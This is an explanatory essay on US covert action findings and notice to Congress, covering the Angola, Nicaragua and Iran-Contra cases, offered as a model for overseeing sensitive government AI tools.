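# Covert action findings and notice to Congress as a check on sensitive government AI

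## How a covert action is authorized and who in Congress is told

A covert action is an operation in which the United States government tries to change political, economic or military conditions in another country while hiding its role. Most people associate such operations with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) lists publicly known cases, including the 1953 coup in Iran, the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, support for the Polish trade union Solidarity, and support for the Afghan mujahidin in the 1980s. DeVine, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, calls the historical record mixed.

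American law permits a covert action on two conditions. The president must sign a determination, called a finding, that the operation is necessary to foreign policy and important to national security. The president must also tell certain members of Congress about it, normally before it starts, but does not need their approval.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has proposed an equivalent of the covert action finding for high-risk national security AI tools. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require notice to Congress but no equivalent of a finding. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, would have to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys it.

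When President Dwight Eisenhower approved the 1953 coup, no law required him to tell Congress. A 1974 statute was the first to require a finding before money could be spent on covert action. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977; these two committees receive the notices today. Congress rewrote the rules in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, and tightened them in 2010. The rules are now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, chiefly in sections 3091, 3093 and 3094. The Senate intelligence committee's summary of its 2026 bill lists no change to them.

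### What counts as a covert action

Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action as government activity to influence conditions abroad, where the intention is that the government's role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition does not depend on the means or the agency. A bribe, a radio station, a shipment of rifles or a piece of software can all qualify, and the Defense Department can run a covert action as well as the CIA. Because the test is what officials intended, an operation remains a covert action even if newspapers expose it in its first week.

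DeVine distinguishes covert operations from clandestine ones, though people often use the words interchangeably. In a covert operation, the government conceals its sponsorship of an activity that others can see, such as a coup. In a clandestine operation, it conceals the activity itself, such as listening through a hidden microphone.

The exceptions take a good deal out of the definition. Congress excluded:

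- activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, traditional measures to keep government programs secure, and administrative work;
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them;
- traditional law enforcement by US law enforcement agencies, and routine support for it;
- routine support for the overt activities of other US agencies abroad.

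The definition of covert action covers a spy paying a foreign newspaper to print a false story, but not a spy stealing a foreign government's plans.

The exception for traditional military activities causes the most trouble because Congress never defined the phrase in the statute. The legislators who settled the final text in 1991 explained that they meant activities under the direction and control of a US military commander, connected with hostilities that were under way or for which national leaders had approved planning. The government's role in the overall operation also had to be apparent or one that it would acknowledge. A 1990 Senate committee report, quoted by DeVine, took a similar approach to "routine support". It treated false papers, foreign currency, maps and hidden stores of weapons as routine if the wider operation would become public. Secretly recruiting or training foreigners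 to take part, or secretly trying to influence public opinion in the target country, went beyond routine support and required a finding.

The Defense Department classifies the same work differently, as "operational preparation of the environment", which it treats as a kind of traditional military activity and so as needing no finding. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that overuse of the term had "made the distinction all but meaningless".

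Two operations that look identical to the people carrying them out can be reported to different members of Congress at different times, depending on whether officials label them covert actions or military activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), prior notice is not typical for sensitive military activities that support a larger operation, and reports on them go to the committees that oversee defense. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has described the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a covert action under a military chain of command, though most people consider it a military operation. In 2018 Congress widened the military exception to include secret military operations in cyberspace.

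No agency may conduct a covert action intended to influence "United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". This ban, too, depends on intent. If officials plant a false story abroad and American newspapers pick it up, the officials have not obviously breached the ban unless they meant that to happen.

### From draft to signature

Section 3093 leaves the drafting of a finding to the executive branch and has no rule on who writes it or who reviews it before it reaches the president. The president must conclude that the action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. These terms are so broad that a president who wants an operation will rarely find them hard to satisfy. The requirements on who takes part and when the president decides are more specific.

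The finding must name every department or agency that may fund the action or play a significant part in it. Staff from outside the CIA who join in must follow either the CIA's rules or written rules of their own agency. The finding must also state whether the president expects any third party to pay for the action, take a significant part in it, or carry it out on the government's behalf. A third party here is someone who is neither part of the government nor one of its contractors and is not subject to its rules, such as a foreign state or a private donor. The finding does not have to name the third party.

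A finding cannot authorize an action that violates the Constitution or any US statute. This restriction does not include international law, so a valid finding can still authorize a covert action that violates another country's sovereignty.

The finding must normally be in writing. If the government has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare a written finding, the president may decide first. Someone must record the decision in writing as it is made, and the White House must turn that record into a formal finding as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of the decision. Even then, the president must approve the action before an agency begins it.

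Congress has explicitly barred findings from authorizing a covert action, or any part of one, that has already taken place, except in an emergency. Without this rule, a signed finding would prove very little, because aides could produce one whenever an operation came to light. Since 2014, the president has also had to keep a written plan for responding to the unauthorized disclosure of each type of activity used in covert action.

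Section 3094 of the U.S. Code bars agencies from spending funds on a covert action "unless and until" the president has issued a finding. The bar covers both money that Congress appropriated and money "otherwise available" to an agency, so an agency cannot avoid it by using funds from another source. Under separate provisions, agencies may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds, and they may spend money that Congress did not appropriate only on activities they report under agreed procedures.

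This general bar on spending requires a finding but not notice, so an agency could satisfy it even if the president signed a finding and told nobody. Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, explains that the first money for a covert action generally comes from the CIA's Reserve for Contingencies, which Congress fills each year and the agency can use without asking for approval. Before releasing reserve money for an intelligence activity, the CIA director must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers, so a few more legislators may learn that something is happening. But Congress wrote this duty to be "consistent with" section 3093, which presumably means the president can also limit who receives this notice or delay it.

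### Who hears, and when

Once the president has approved a finding, there are three ways for it to reach Congress. The president chooses among them.

| | Ordinary notice | Limited notice | No prior notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears | Both intelligence committees | Eight congressional leaders, and any other leaders the president adds | Both intelligence committees |
| When | As soon as possible after approval, and before the action starts | Before the action starts | "In a timely fashion" |
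| Test for using it | None; this is the default | Limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" | None in the text |
| What else the president owes | A signed copy for the chair of each committee | A signed copy for each chair, written reasons for the limit, and a general description for the other committee members | A signed copy for each chair, and a statement of reasons for the lack of prior notice |

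Under ordinary notice, the report must be in writing and must come before the action begins, but the statute sets no waiting period. A president can lawfully sign a finding in the morning, inform the committees at noon and start the operation that afternoon, which leaves members a few hours to object. Section 3093 is therefore weaker than report-and-wait laws, under which an action may start only after a set number of days has passed.

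The last column of the table is the strangest part of the scheme because the president must make a formal determination about vital interests to limit notice to eight people, but need only explain afterwards to give no prior notice at all. Erwin reads the provision as recognizing that the president may have constitutional authority to withhold prior notice, a point on which Congress and the White House have never agreed. The law sets no specific deadline for "timely" notice, and the two sides have disputed the word's meaning since Iran-Contra.

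Erwin also points out that a president who skips prior notice must later inform the full committees. The statute does not provide for late notice to only the eight leaders. A president who wants to keep the audience small therefore has a reason to give notice early, which may be the most useful incentive in this section of the statute.

The duty to inform Congress continues after notice of the finding. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, including significant failures. They must also hand over material that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for the action. Both duties apply only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting secret sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters.

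How much officials can hold back under that phrase is unclear. But under section 3091, the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, officials may not withhold classified information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. The president must also ensure that the committees hear promptly of any illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action taken or planned.

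Operations grow, and a finding signed for a small one could end up covering a large one. Congress dealt with this by requiring written notice of any "significant change" in an approved covert action, and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. That notice follows the same routes as the finding itself. In judging whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider whether it:

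- involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- requires an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
- results in the spending of significant funds or other resources;
- requires notice under the funding rules of section 3094;
- creates a significant risk of disclosing intelligence sources or methods;
- carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to US diplomatic relations if it came out without authorization.

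The president weighs these factors, and no single one is decisive. The list still describes fairly well when an outsider would want to be told again. Two of its items, the risk to life and the expansion of authorities, would apply to many kinds of secret program with little rewording.

### The Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four

The eight leaders, known as the Gang of Eight, are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Four always come from the majority in their chamber and four from the minority. One party currently leads both chambers. *After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026) reports that the Democrats won both in the November 2026 elections, so the majority and minority seats will change hands in January 2027. The group will remain evenly split, but the committee chairs,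 who receive the signed copies of findings, will change.

Congress created the group after a failed rescue mission in 1980. President Jimmy Carter had sent the military to free American hostages in Iran and, fearing a leak, had not told the intelligence committees beforehand. Most members sympathized, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took it as a sign of distrust. He suggested that future presidents inform a smaller number, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress adopted the idea later that year as a compromise that let the president consult Congress without informing both full committees. When legislators revised the law in 1991, they wrote in their report that the limited notice was for covert actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", but they left risk to life out of the statute.

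Congress added further conditions in 2010. The president must tell the remaining committee members that a finding has gone only to the leaders, and must give them a general description of it. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to every committee member or submit a new statement of why limited access remains essential. That statement goes to the eight leaders, who already know about the operation, and it starts another 180 days. Congress set no limit on renewals, so a president who restates the reasons every 180 days can keep a finding from most committee members indefinitely. The president must also record which members received a finding and when, which makes it harder to dispute later who knew.

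It is less settled whether the eight may pass on what they hear. The sponsors of the 1980 law said in debate that the leaders would decide when to inform the full committees, and they expected the committees to write procedures for this. Erwin found that the committees' rules did not appear to contain any, and that the procedures that did exist seemed to have come at the executive branch's insistence.

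The Gang of Four is an older, less formal arrangement that includes the four intelligence committee leaders but not the party leaders of the two chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, from 2013, traces the practice of briefing a few committee leaders to the years before the intelligence committees existed. Since 1980, officials have used these briefings mostly for sensitive activities other than covert action, especially intelligence collection programs. The briefings are generally oral, and neither the statute nor the two committees' rules provide for them.

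The executive branch points to section 3092 of the U.S. Code, which covers the reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions. It imposes the same "fully and currently informed" duty, with the same "due regard" qualification. At the hearings on his nomination as Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper argued that this wording gave the director latitude in how to inform the committees, but not in whether to inform them. Some critics answer that Gang of Four briefings are unlawful because they have no basis in statute. A president who limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight must make a determination, write down the reasons and revisit them every 180 days. None of these requirements apply to an official who briefs the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023, however, that officials sometimes also brief the Gang of Eight on sensitive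 activities that are not covert actions.

### Notice without consent

Nobody in either group can forbid the operation. Congress adopted this rule in 1980 at the urging of Senator Howard Baker, and it remains in section 3091. The law is not to be read as "requiring the approval of the congressional intelligence committees as a condition precedent" to starting any "significant anticipated intelligence activity", and covert actions count as intelligence activities for this purpose. The president may therefore proceed immediately even if both committees object unanimously. Congress could not give its committees a veto simply by deleting the clause, because the Constitution also bars one.

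Britain, by contrast, has a "double lock" on its most intrusive surveillance powers, according to *Authorisations*, a page published by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which supervises those powers. An authority generally applies to a minister for a warrant. If the minister decides to issue it, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must also approve it. Under section 23 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the judge reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its aim, using the principles a court would apply in reviewing a government decision. The judge does not decide the case afresh but can refuse approval.

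The British system also has an emergency exception. In urgent cases, such as an immediate threat to life, a warrant can take effect before the judge has seen it. The judge must then be told and may quash it. An American president who acts in an emergency must produce a written finding within 48 hours and report to Congress, but no congressional committee can quash the decision.

The comparison between the double lock and notice to Congress is imperfect, because a surveillance warrant usually concerns identifiable targets and judges have long practice in weighing necessity and proportionality. Few judges would claim to know whether the United States should secretly arm a rebel movement. Still, the comparison helps define a second lock, which in the strict sense is held by a body that is independent of the official who gives the order and can stop the action. The double lock meets that standard,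 but notice to Congress does not under the text of the statute.

Notice to Congress may act as a second check through three different effects, and a rule can easily produce one of them without the others.

These rules may force the president to decide deliberately. Someone has to write down the operation's aim, name the agencies and ask for a signature, and after that the president cannot plausibly blame subordinates. Most of this effect comes from the finding and the ban on spending without one, and would exist even if no legislator saw the document. Notice to Congress adds to the effect, because a president who knows that leaders of the opposing party will soon see the finding has some reason to ask whether it would embarrass the administration.

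Notice may also inform people outside the executive branch. The statute is strong here in principle, since it covers every covert action and includes the minority party. Its weakness is that the president chooses who is told and has considerable say over when. Eight leaders with many other duties are a poorer audience than two committees with staff, and a committee that learns of an operation after it has ended can only investigate it.

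Finally, notice may allow members of Congress to stop the action through influence, though they have no formal power to do so. Erwin reports that some observers believe an administration would think hard before going ahead over the objections of the members it had told. Those members could also press their colleagues not to refill the contingency reserve, but that takes time, and the operation may already have run for months on the money in the reserve. It also works only if the colleagues know what they are refusing to pay for, and under limited notice they may not.

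The statute doesn't show how far presidents and legislators have used notice for each of these purposes, and the answer matters for government AI. If notice has mainly made presidents think before signing, a signed determination for AI might be worth having even if few people read it. If notice has been valuable because legislators stopped some actions, a duty to tell them about AI would need time and money behind it, and perhaps a right to refuse.

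## Angola and Nicaragua: committees that were told and cut off the money

Members of Congress who hear of a covert action cannot forbid it, but Congress can refuse to pay for it. It did so twice during the Cold War, cutting off CIA aid to two armed movements in Angola in 1976 and to rebels in Nicaragua in 1984. Some legislators knew of each operation early on and raised doubts, but this had little effect. Congress acted only when the CIA needed more money and a majority was ready to refuse it.

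### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment

Before 1974, no law required the CIA to notify Congress of covert action. The agency dealt with small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees, and according to a CIA paper on this period, its directors told senior members about large operations as a courtesy. *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's history of its dealings with Congress, dates the first documented case of prior notice to 1961, when CIA director Allen Dulles described the planned Bay of Pigs invasion to members of two House subcommittees.

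Legislators who knew about an operation could already cut its funding. In 1968, the leaders of the two appropriations subcommittees cut off CIA funds for a rural development program in South Vietnam and left the Pentagon to decide whether to pay for it. But legislators never heard about most operations. A Senate inquiry under Frank Church later counted more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975. It found that nobody outside the CIA had ever reviewed three-quarters of them.

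Secrecy also protected presidents, because nobody had to write down what they had approved. The Church inquiry established that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro but found no document in which Eisenhower or Kennedy specifically authorized the assassination of a foreign official.

Congress changed the rules for covert action after learning what the CIA had done in Chile. In 1970, President Richard Nixon had ordered the agency to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming Chile's president, and the agency's records contain no sign that it told anyone in Congress. William Colby, by then the CIA director, described part of the operation to a House subcommittee in closed session in April 1974. Representative Michael Harrington used House rules to read the transcript and took its substance to the press. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment became law that December.

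The amendment required the president to approve each covert action personally, in a signed finding that it was important to national security, so a president could no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. The amendment also required "timely notice" to the "appropriate committees" of Congress, though not necessarily before an operation began. Officials took these to be the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees in each chamber, six in all. The new intelligence committees brought the number to eight in 1977.

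Eight committees did not provide much more oversight than a few subcommittees had. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that the briefings were oral and often cursory. Only the chair, the senior minority member and one or two aides attended, and they could not tell anyone else what they heard. Frank Carlucci, the CIA's deputy director, complained to the House Intelligence Committee in 1978 that the amendment had left the agency's capacity for covert action "moribund".

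The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 limited notice of covert action to the two intelligence committees, and none of the six committees that lost notice publicly objected. Hughes-Ryan remained law until Congress repealed it in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 1991, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*.

### Angola, 1975 to 1976

Portugal's colony Angola was due to become independent on November 11, 1975, and three armed movements were fighting to govern it. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA). In July 1975, President Gerald Ford signed a finding authorizing aid to its two rivals, the National Front for the Liberation of Angola and the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA). South Africa, then under apartheid, also supported UNITA.

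Worry about Congress influenced the plan from the start. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm, 2025) quotes records of White House meetings that summer. In those meetings, Colby argued for giving the two movements money and letting them buy their own weapons, to "keep Congress off our backs". He also resisted a larger sum while the House was working on the CIA's budget. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger replied "Incredible" when Colby told him that the administration would have to brief six committees.

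The briefings began in late July. The State Department memo *SFRC* (1975), dated July 24, records that the CIA had already spoken to some members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and that the committee's staff wanted a senior official to explain the policy. Four days later, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll appeared before the committee's Africa subcommittee in closed session. His cable to Kissinger, *SFRC Subcommittee Hearing on Angola* (1975), reports that the subcommittee's chair, Dick Clark of Iowa, stayed for the full hour and three-quarters. Four other senators, including Joe Biden, attended for part of it.

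Clark and Biden later said that they had put their opposition on the record that July. American money began to flow in August anyway.

In January 1976, Kissinger testified to Clark's subcommittee that officials had briefed eight committees on 24 occasions and had seen "no indication of basic opposition" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *U.S. Involvement in Civil War in Angola*, 1976). These were the six committees that Hughes-Ryan covered, the Church Committee, and a similar committee in the House. Kissinger's prepared text made a stronger claim, that the briefings had not foreshadowed any opposition in principle. Biden disputed that claim, and Kissinger withdrew it.

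The list of briefings Kissinger attached to his testimony omits Ingersoll's July 28 session. It also shows that about 100 of the roughly 150 representatives he counted as informed attended a single closed session on December 18, the day before the Senate voted to end the program.

Clark asked Kissinger whether the administration used such briefings to find out what Congress wanted. Kissinger answered that it took members' opinions seriously but did not feel legally bound to follow all of them. He said the administration would have reconsidered if it had met "determined opposition", a standard that left the administration to judge how determined the opposition was.

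Clark objected, and in August he went to southern Africa, where he learned of South Africa's part in the war. *Clark Amendment article*, a historical essay hosted by Brooklyn College, says State Department officials defied him, while some CIA officers, who feared the damage if the press exposed the operation, gave his party detailed information. The *New York Times* described the covert program in September. In November, Colby acknowledged in a closed session of the Foreign Relations Committee that the United States was supplying arms, and his testimony leaked to the *Times* the next day.

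By then, the program was running out of money. A CIA deputy director told the committee that aid had reached $32 million. Edward Mulcahy, a State Department official who arrived late and had not heard this, said that American involvement had not grown since 1974. The committee voted unanimously to send the full Senate Clark's amendment barring covert aid to the Angolan factions. According to the *Clark Amendment article*, most members acted less from agreement with Clark than from disgust at Mulcahy's testimony.

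Clark had attached the amendment to a foreign aid bill that the Senate would not take up until January. Senator John Tunney of California found a faster route in the $112 billion defense appropriations bill. It was in its last stage before the Senate, but the parliamentarian advised that members could still amend it. Ford could hardly veto the military's budget over Angola. Some senators wanted to wait until after Christmas. But Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted the bill passed and urged an immediate vote, according to *Angola*, an episode of the television news program The Robert MacNeil Report.

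Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 611* (1975) records that the Senate adopted Tunney's amendment by 54 votes to 22 on December 19, 1975. Voteview also shows that senators had voted 72 to 26 the day before against a milder version that would only have kept Americans out of the fighting unless Congress authorized it. The House agreed to Tunney's text on January 27, 1976, by 323 votes to 99, according to Voteview, and Ford signed the bill on February 9.

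Tunney's ban covered only the money in that year's defense bill. Clark's amendment, which became law in June 1976, had no end date and barred military aid to any Angolan group unless Congress expressly authorized it.

George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, told a House subcommittee how the program ended in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Bush* (1976). He wrote that officials had approved $31.7 million in all, and that the CIA's comptroller had released the last part only nine days before the Senate vote. Once the ban became law, the CIA canceled weapons shipments still on their way and stopped recruiting foreign fighters. It set aside $3,849,964 to wind up the program, including food, shelter and resettlement for followers of the two movements.

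The MPLA won the war. Kissinger blamed Congress, testifying that Cuba had more than doubled its forces after the Senate vote. The *Clark Amendment article* says the American-backed side had collapsed before Congress acted.

### What stopped the Angola program

Clark and Biden knew about the program in July and the aid still began in August, so notice alone did not stop it. But notice gave Clark the facts weeks before the newspapers had them, and a reason to go to Africa and check. Without it, the Foreign Relations Committee would probably have had no well-informed opponent of the program when the money ran short.

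The press made Angola a national issue when a growing number of legislators, Time reported, feared another Vietnam. But press coverage and notice to Congress are hard to separate as causes of the funding cutoff, because the November leak came out of a closed briefing. Colby had foreseen this in June, when Ford told him not to worry about six committees and he answered that his concern was "leakage and scandal".

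The budget calendar determined when Congress could act and may have determined the result. Kissinger believed that with more time he could change opinion by presenting the program as resistance to Soviet expansion. If the defense bill had passed a week earlier, Tunney would have had nothing to amend, and Clark's proposal would have had to wait until the new year.

Nedal and Schramm argue that laws were neither necessary nor sufficient to restrain the executive, and that much of the restraint came from legislators' attention. The White House records partly support this, since officials limited the operation before Congress had banned anything. But much of Colby and Kissinger's complaint was about having to brief so many committees, which Hughes-Ryan required. And Ford approved $31.7 million despite their fear of Congress.

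Members also could not rely on what they heard. Nedal and Schramm found that Mulcahy admitted to colleagues he had been "fuzzing over" details of American support for UNITA. In 1978, the new Senate Intelligence Committee looked into the program again and drafted a report accusing the CIA of "misinforming and misleading the Congress".

The ban lasted nine years, during which the Carter and Reagan administrations encouraged countries such as South Africa and Saudi Arabia to support UNITA. By 1985 opinion in Congress had shifted, and the House voted 236 to 185 in July to allow military aid again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. The repeal took effect in August. In November, President Ronald Reagan signed a new finding for nonlethal aid to UNITA, and at the White House's insistence only the Gang of Eight received notice.

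### Nicaragua, 1981 to 1984

In December 1981, Reagan signed a finding that authorized paramilitary training for Nicaraguan exiles, who became known as the contras. They opposed the Sandinistas, the left-wing movement that had taken power in 1979. The administration said it wanted only to stop Nicaragua from sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador.

Both intelligence committees received notice. Members of the House committee worried that the contras were few, had no unified command and did not agree on their goals, and that the operation would draw in American troops. William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, assured them that he understood and promised a status report every two months.

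A year later, the contras were clearly trying to overthrow the Sandinistas, and Representative Thomas Harkin proposed banning all support for them. Edward Boland, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, offered a milder substitute that prohibited aid "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua" or provoking a military clash between Nicaragua and Honduras. The House passed it 411 to 0 in December 1982, and Reagan signed it because it allowed the aid to continue.

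The first Boland Amendment was weak because it depended on the purpose of the aid. The administration could say that its purpose was to intercept weapons, whatever the contras did with the help. Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Patrick Leahy of the Senate Intelligence Committee each visited the region in early 1983 and returned doubting that the CIA was obeying the law. Reagan told a joint session of Congress in April that the aim was still to stop the flow of arms.

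In July 1983, the House voted 228 to 195 to end covert support for military operations in Nicaragua. The Senate committee, which had a Republican majority, instead asked for a clearer statement of the program's goals before it would vote for more money. Reagan discussed a new finding with the committee's chair, Barry Goldwater, and other senators, and signed it on September 19. The finding kept CIA personnel out of paramilitary activities and added the goal of bringing the Sandinistas into negotiations with their neighbors. Legislators were able to help shape the finding before Reagan signed it because the program needed their votes.

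The two committees agreed to cap contra funding at $24 million for the coming year. They also prohibited the CIA from covering any shortfall from its contingency reserve, which it could normally spend without asking for approval. If the contras needed more, the administration would have to return to Congress.

### The mined harbors

Under the cap, the administration was unsure of getting any more money, so in early 1984 it told the CIA to intensify the campaign and force a decisive outcome. Congress can hardly have wanted this escalation. The new attacks included laying mines in Nicaraguan harbors to keep ships out, and they used up the $24 million within months.

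On April 6, 1984, as the Senate was taking up a request for more funds, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was behind the mining. The report surprised Goldwater, whose committee had voted to keep the program going. He wrote to Casey that he was "pissed off" and that "this is no way to run a railroad". Four days after the article, the Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining.

Goldwater said publicly that the CIA had failed to keep his committee "fully and currently informed", as the 1980 act required. Casey disagreed, pointing out that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings and briefed one member separately. Goldwater and Moynihan, the committee's vice chairman, insisted that Casey had either not told them about it or not drawn enough attention to it. Moynihan announced on television that he was resigning as vice chairman and returned only after Casey apologized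 and conceded that the notice had been inadequate.

By Casey's account, the committee had the information, and its members might have asked more questions. But most of them regarded the mining as close to an act of war, and few people would expect to learn of such a thing from a remark at a hearing. Casey could therefore have told the senators about the mining without their understanding him. In late May, Goldwater sent Casey a copy of the 1980 act with the duty to inform the committees underlined.

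The quarrel led to a written agreement, approved by Reagan, that became known as the Casey Accords. According to the CIA history, Casey agreed to send a "scope paper" with each finding, describing the precise activities planned and the risks and gains of each. He also agreed to tell the committees about any new activity under an existing finding if it was politically sensitive or had gone to the president for approval. The harbor mining would have met both conditions.

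Despite the accords, the committees were complaining by 1985 that notice came too slowly, that they were not seeing the text of findings, and that the administration was limiting notice to the Gang of Eight too often. Casey proposed new procedures that would let the president withhold all notice until he chose to give it, and both committees refused. In June 1986, the Senate committee accepted a promise that Casey would make "every reasonable effort" to inform it as soon as practicable. The House committee was still negotiating in November, when the Iran-Contra affair came to light and cast doubt on the Senate committee's agreement.

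The mining damaged the contra program more than any earlier objection had. American money for the contras ran out in May 1984, and in August the House approved a second Boland Amendment, which Reagan signed on October 12 as part of a large spending bill. Under the amendment, the government's intent no longer mattered, and the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "engaged in intelligence activities" could not spend money that would have the effect of supporting the contras, directly or indirectly. White House staff raised money for the contras from other sources.

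Congress then changed its mind, as it did over Angola. It approved $27 million in humanitarian aid for the contras in 1985 and $100 million, mostly lethal aid, in 1986.

### Operations that needed more money

In Angola and Nicaragua, the CIA was supporting armed forces with no fixed end date and at a growing cost. Officials had to ask for more money within months, while Congress could still stop the operations. Even if Nixon had told the committees about his attempt to start a coup in Chile in 1970, they would not have had that opportunity, because the CIA had less than two months between Allende's election victory and the vote to confirm him. In Nicaragua, the Senate condemned the mines only after they had been laid.

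An operation's need for money restrained it only if a majority in Congress wanted to refuse the funds. From 1980, the CIA armed guerrillas fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. This operation was also open-ended and became far more expensive, but both intelligence committees knew about it and supported it. One House member, Charles Wilson, secured $40 million more than the administration had requested, and in 1984 Casey told the Saudi government that the American contribution would rise to $250 million the next year. When Reagan decided in 1986 to supply Stinger antiaircraft missiles, Casey informed only the leaders and staff directors of the two committees, two days afterwards. Neither committee held a follow-up hearing.

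Lee Hamilton, who had succeeded Boland as chair of the House Intelligence Committee, faced the same problem over Angola. In March 1986, Reagan approved lethal aid to UNITA, and this time the full committees received briefings. Hamilton thought the aid was a major escalation and proposed barring all aid to UNITA until Congress had publicly debated and approved it. His committee backed the proposal, but the House rejected it in September, 229 to 186.

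## Iran-Contra: a finding kept from Congress for ten months

In June 1986, William Casey promised the Senate Intelligence Committee that he would tell it about covert actions as soon as practicable. He had already been hiding one from it for months. President Reagan had approved selling American missiles to Iran in the hope that it would persuade its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages, and had ordered Casey not to tell Congress. Members found out in November, when a Beirut magazine printed the story. Three weeks later the administration admitted that some of Iran's money had gone to the contras, despite the Boland amendments.

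Two investigations produced the fullest accounts. House and Senate select committees held joint hearings in 1987, and an abridged edition of their findings appeared as *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (U.S. Congress, 1988). Lawrence Walsh, a prosecutor appointed by a federal court to work independently of the Justice Department, brought the criminal cases. His conclusions are in the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* and in chapters on the officials involved.

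### A finding signed after the fact

The sales began through Israel, before anyone had written a finding. In August and September 1985, Israel sent Iran 504 American-made TOW antitank missiles, and one hostage was released. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, testified that the president had approved the first sale. Reagan at first confirmed this and later said he could not recall.

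In November the CIA became directly involved. Israel wanted to send HAWK antiaircraft missiles to Iran, and Oliver North needed a plane to carry them. North was a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign policy and defense. The CIA supplied a plane from an airline it secretly owned, and the plane delivered 18 missiles. The Iranians had expected a weapon that could hit high-flying Soviet reconnaissance aircraft. HAWKs could not, and the Iranians demanded that the missiles be removed.

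Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, heard about the flight only afterwards. He said there should be no more flights until he had looked into it. He tentatively concluded that the agency had needed a finding, and dictated one. His draft described the operation as help for private parties trying to free the hostages, and allowed "certain foreign materiel and munitions" to go to Iran. It directed Casey "not to brief the Congress" until the president decided otherwise. It also declared all earlier actions by US officials in the effort "hereby ratified".

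Casey sent the draft to the White House on November 26, and his deputy, John McMahon, kept asking whether Reagan had signed it. On December 5, John Poindexter, who had just replaced McFarlane, put it before the president at his daily briefing, and Reagan signed it. Poindexter had not consulted the attorney general. He made no copies and kept the original at the NSC. Reagan later said he did not recall signing it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

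Most of the cabinet did not know about the finding either. *Iran-Contra Affair* (U.S. Congress, 1987), a fuller text of the committees' report, describes how Reagan met his senior advisers two days after the signing to discuss further sales. Secretary of State George Shultz, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the White House chief of staff opposed the plan. Weinberger said it would break the arms embargo on Iran and the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts what other countries may do with weapons they get from the United States. Shultz recalled Reagan answering that the American people would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages "over this legal question". According to McMahon and Weinberger, nobody mentioned the HAWK flight or the finding. Weinberger went back to the Pentagon believing the plan would not go ahead.

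### The January finding and the diversion

Israel revived the plan to sell arms to Iran with a new proposal in early January 1986. Reagan signed a draft of a broader finding on January 6 and the final version on January 17, again with an order that Congress not be told. Poindexter had disliked the December finding because it described a plain trade of arms for hostages. According to the Independent Counsel's *Paul B. Thompson*, the new finding presented the sales as part of an effort to improve relations with moderates in Iran's government. Thompson, Poindexter's military assistant, showed it to three CIA officials, but the CIA did not receive a copy at the time, even though it was to carry out the operation.

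The missiles would now come from American stocks. The Defense Department would sell them to the CIA, which would sell them to Iran through companies run by Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner Albert Hakim. Attorney General Edwin Meese gave oral advice on the finding but did not do the research that a written opinion would have required.

A separate law required the administration to report covert arms transfers, but only if a single item was worth more than $1 million. One TOW or HAWK missile cost less than that, so the rule did not apply, even though two of the shipments were worth $10 million or more.

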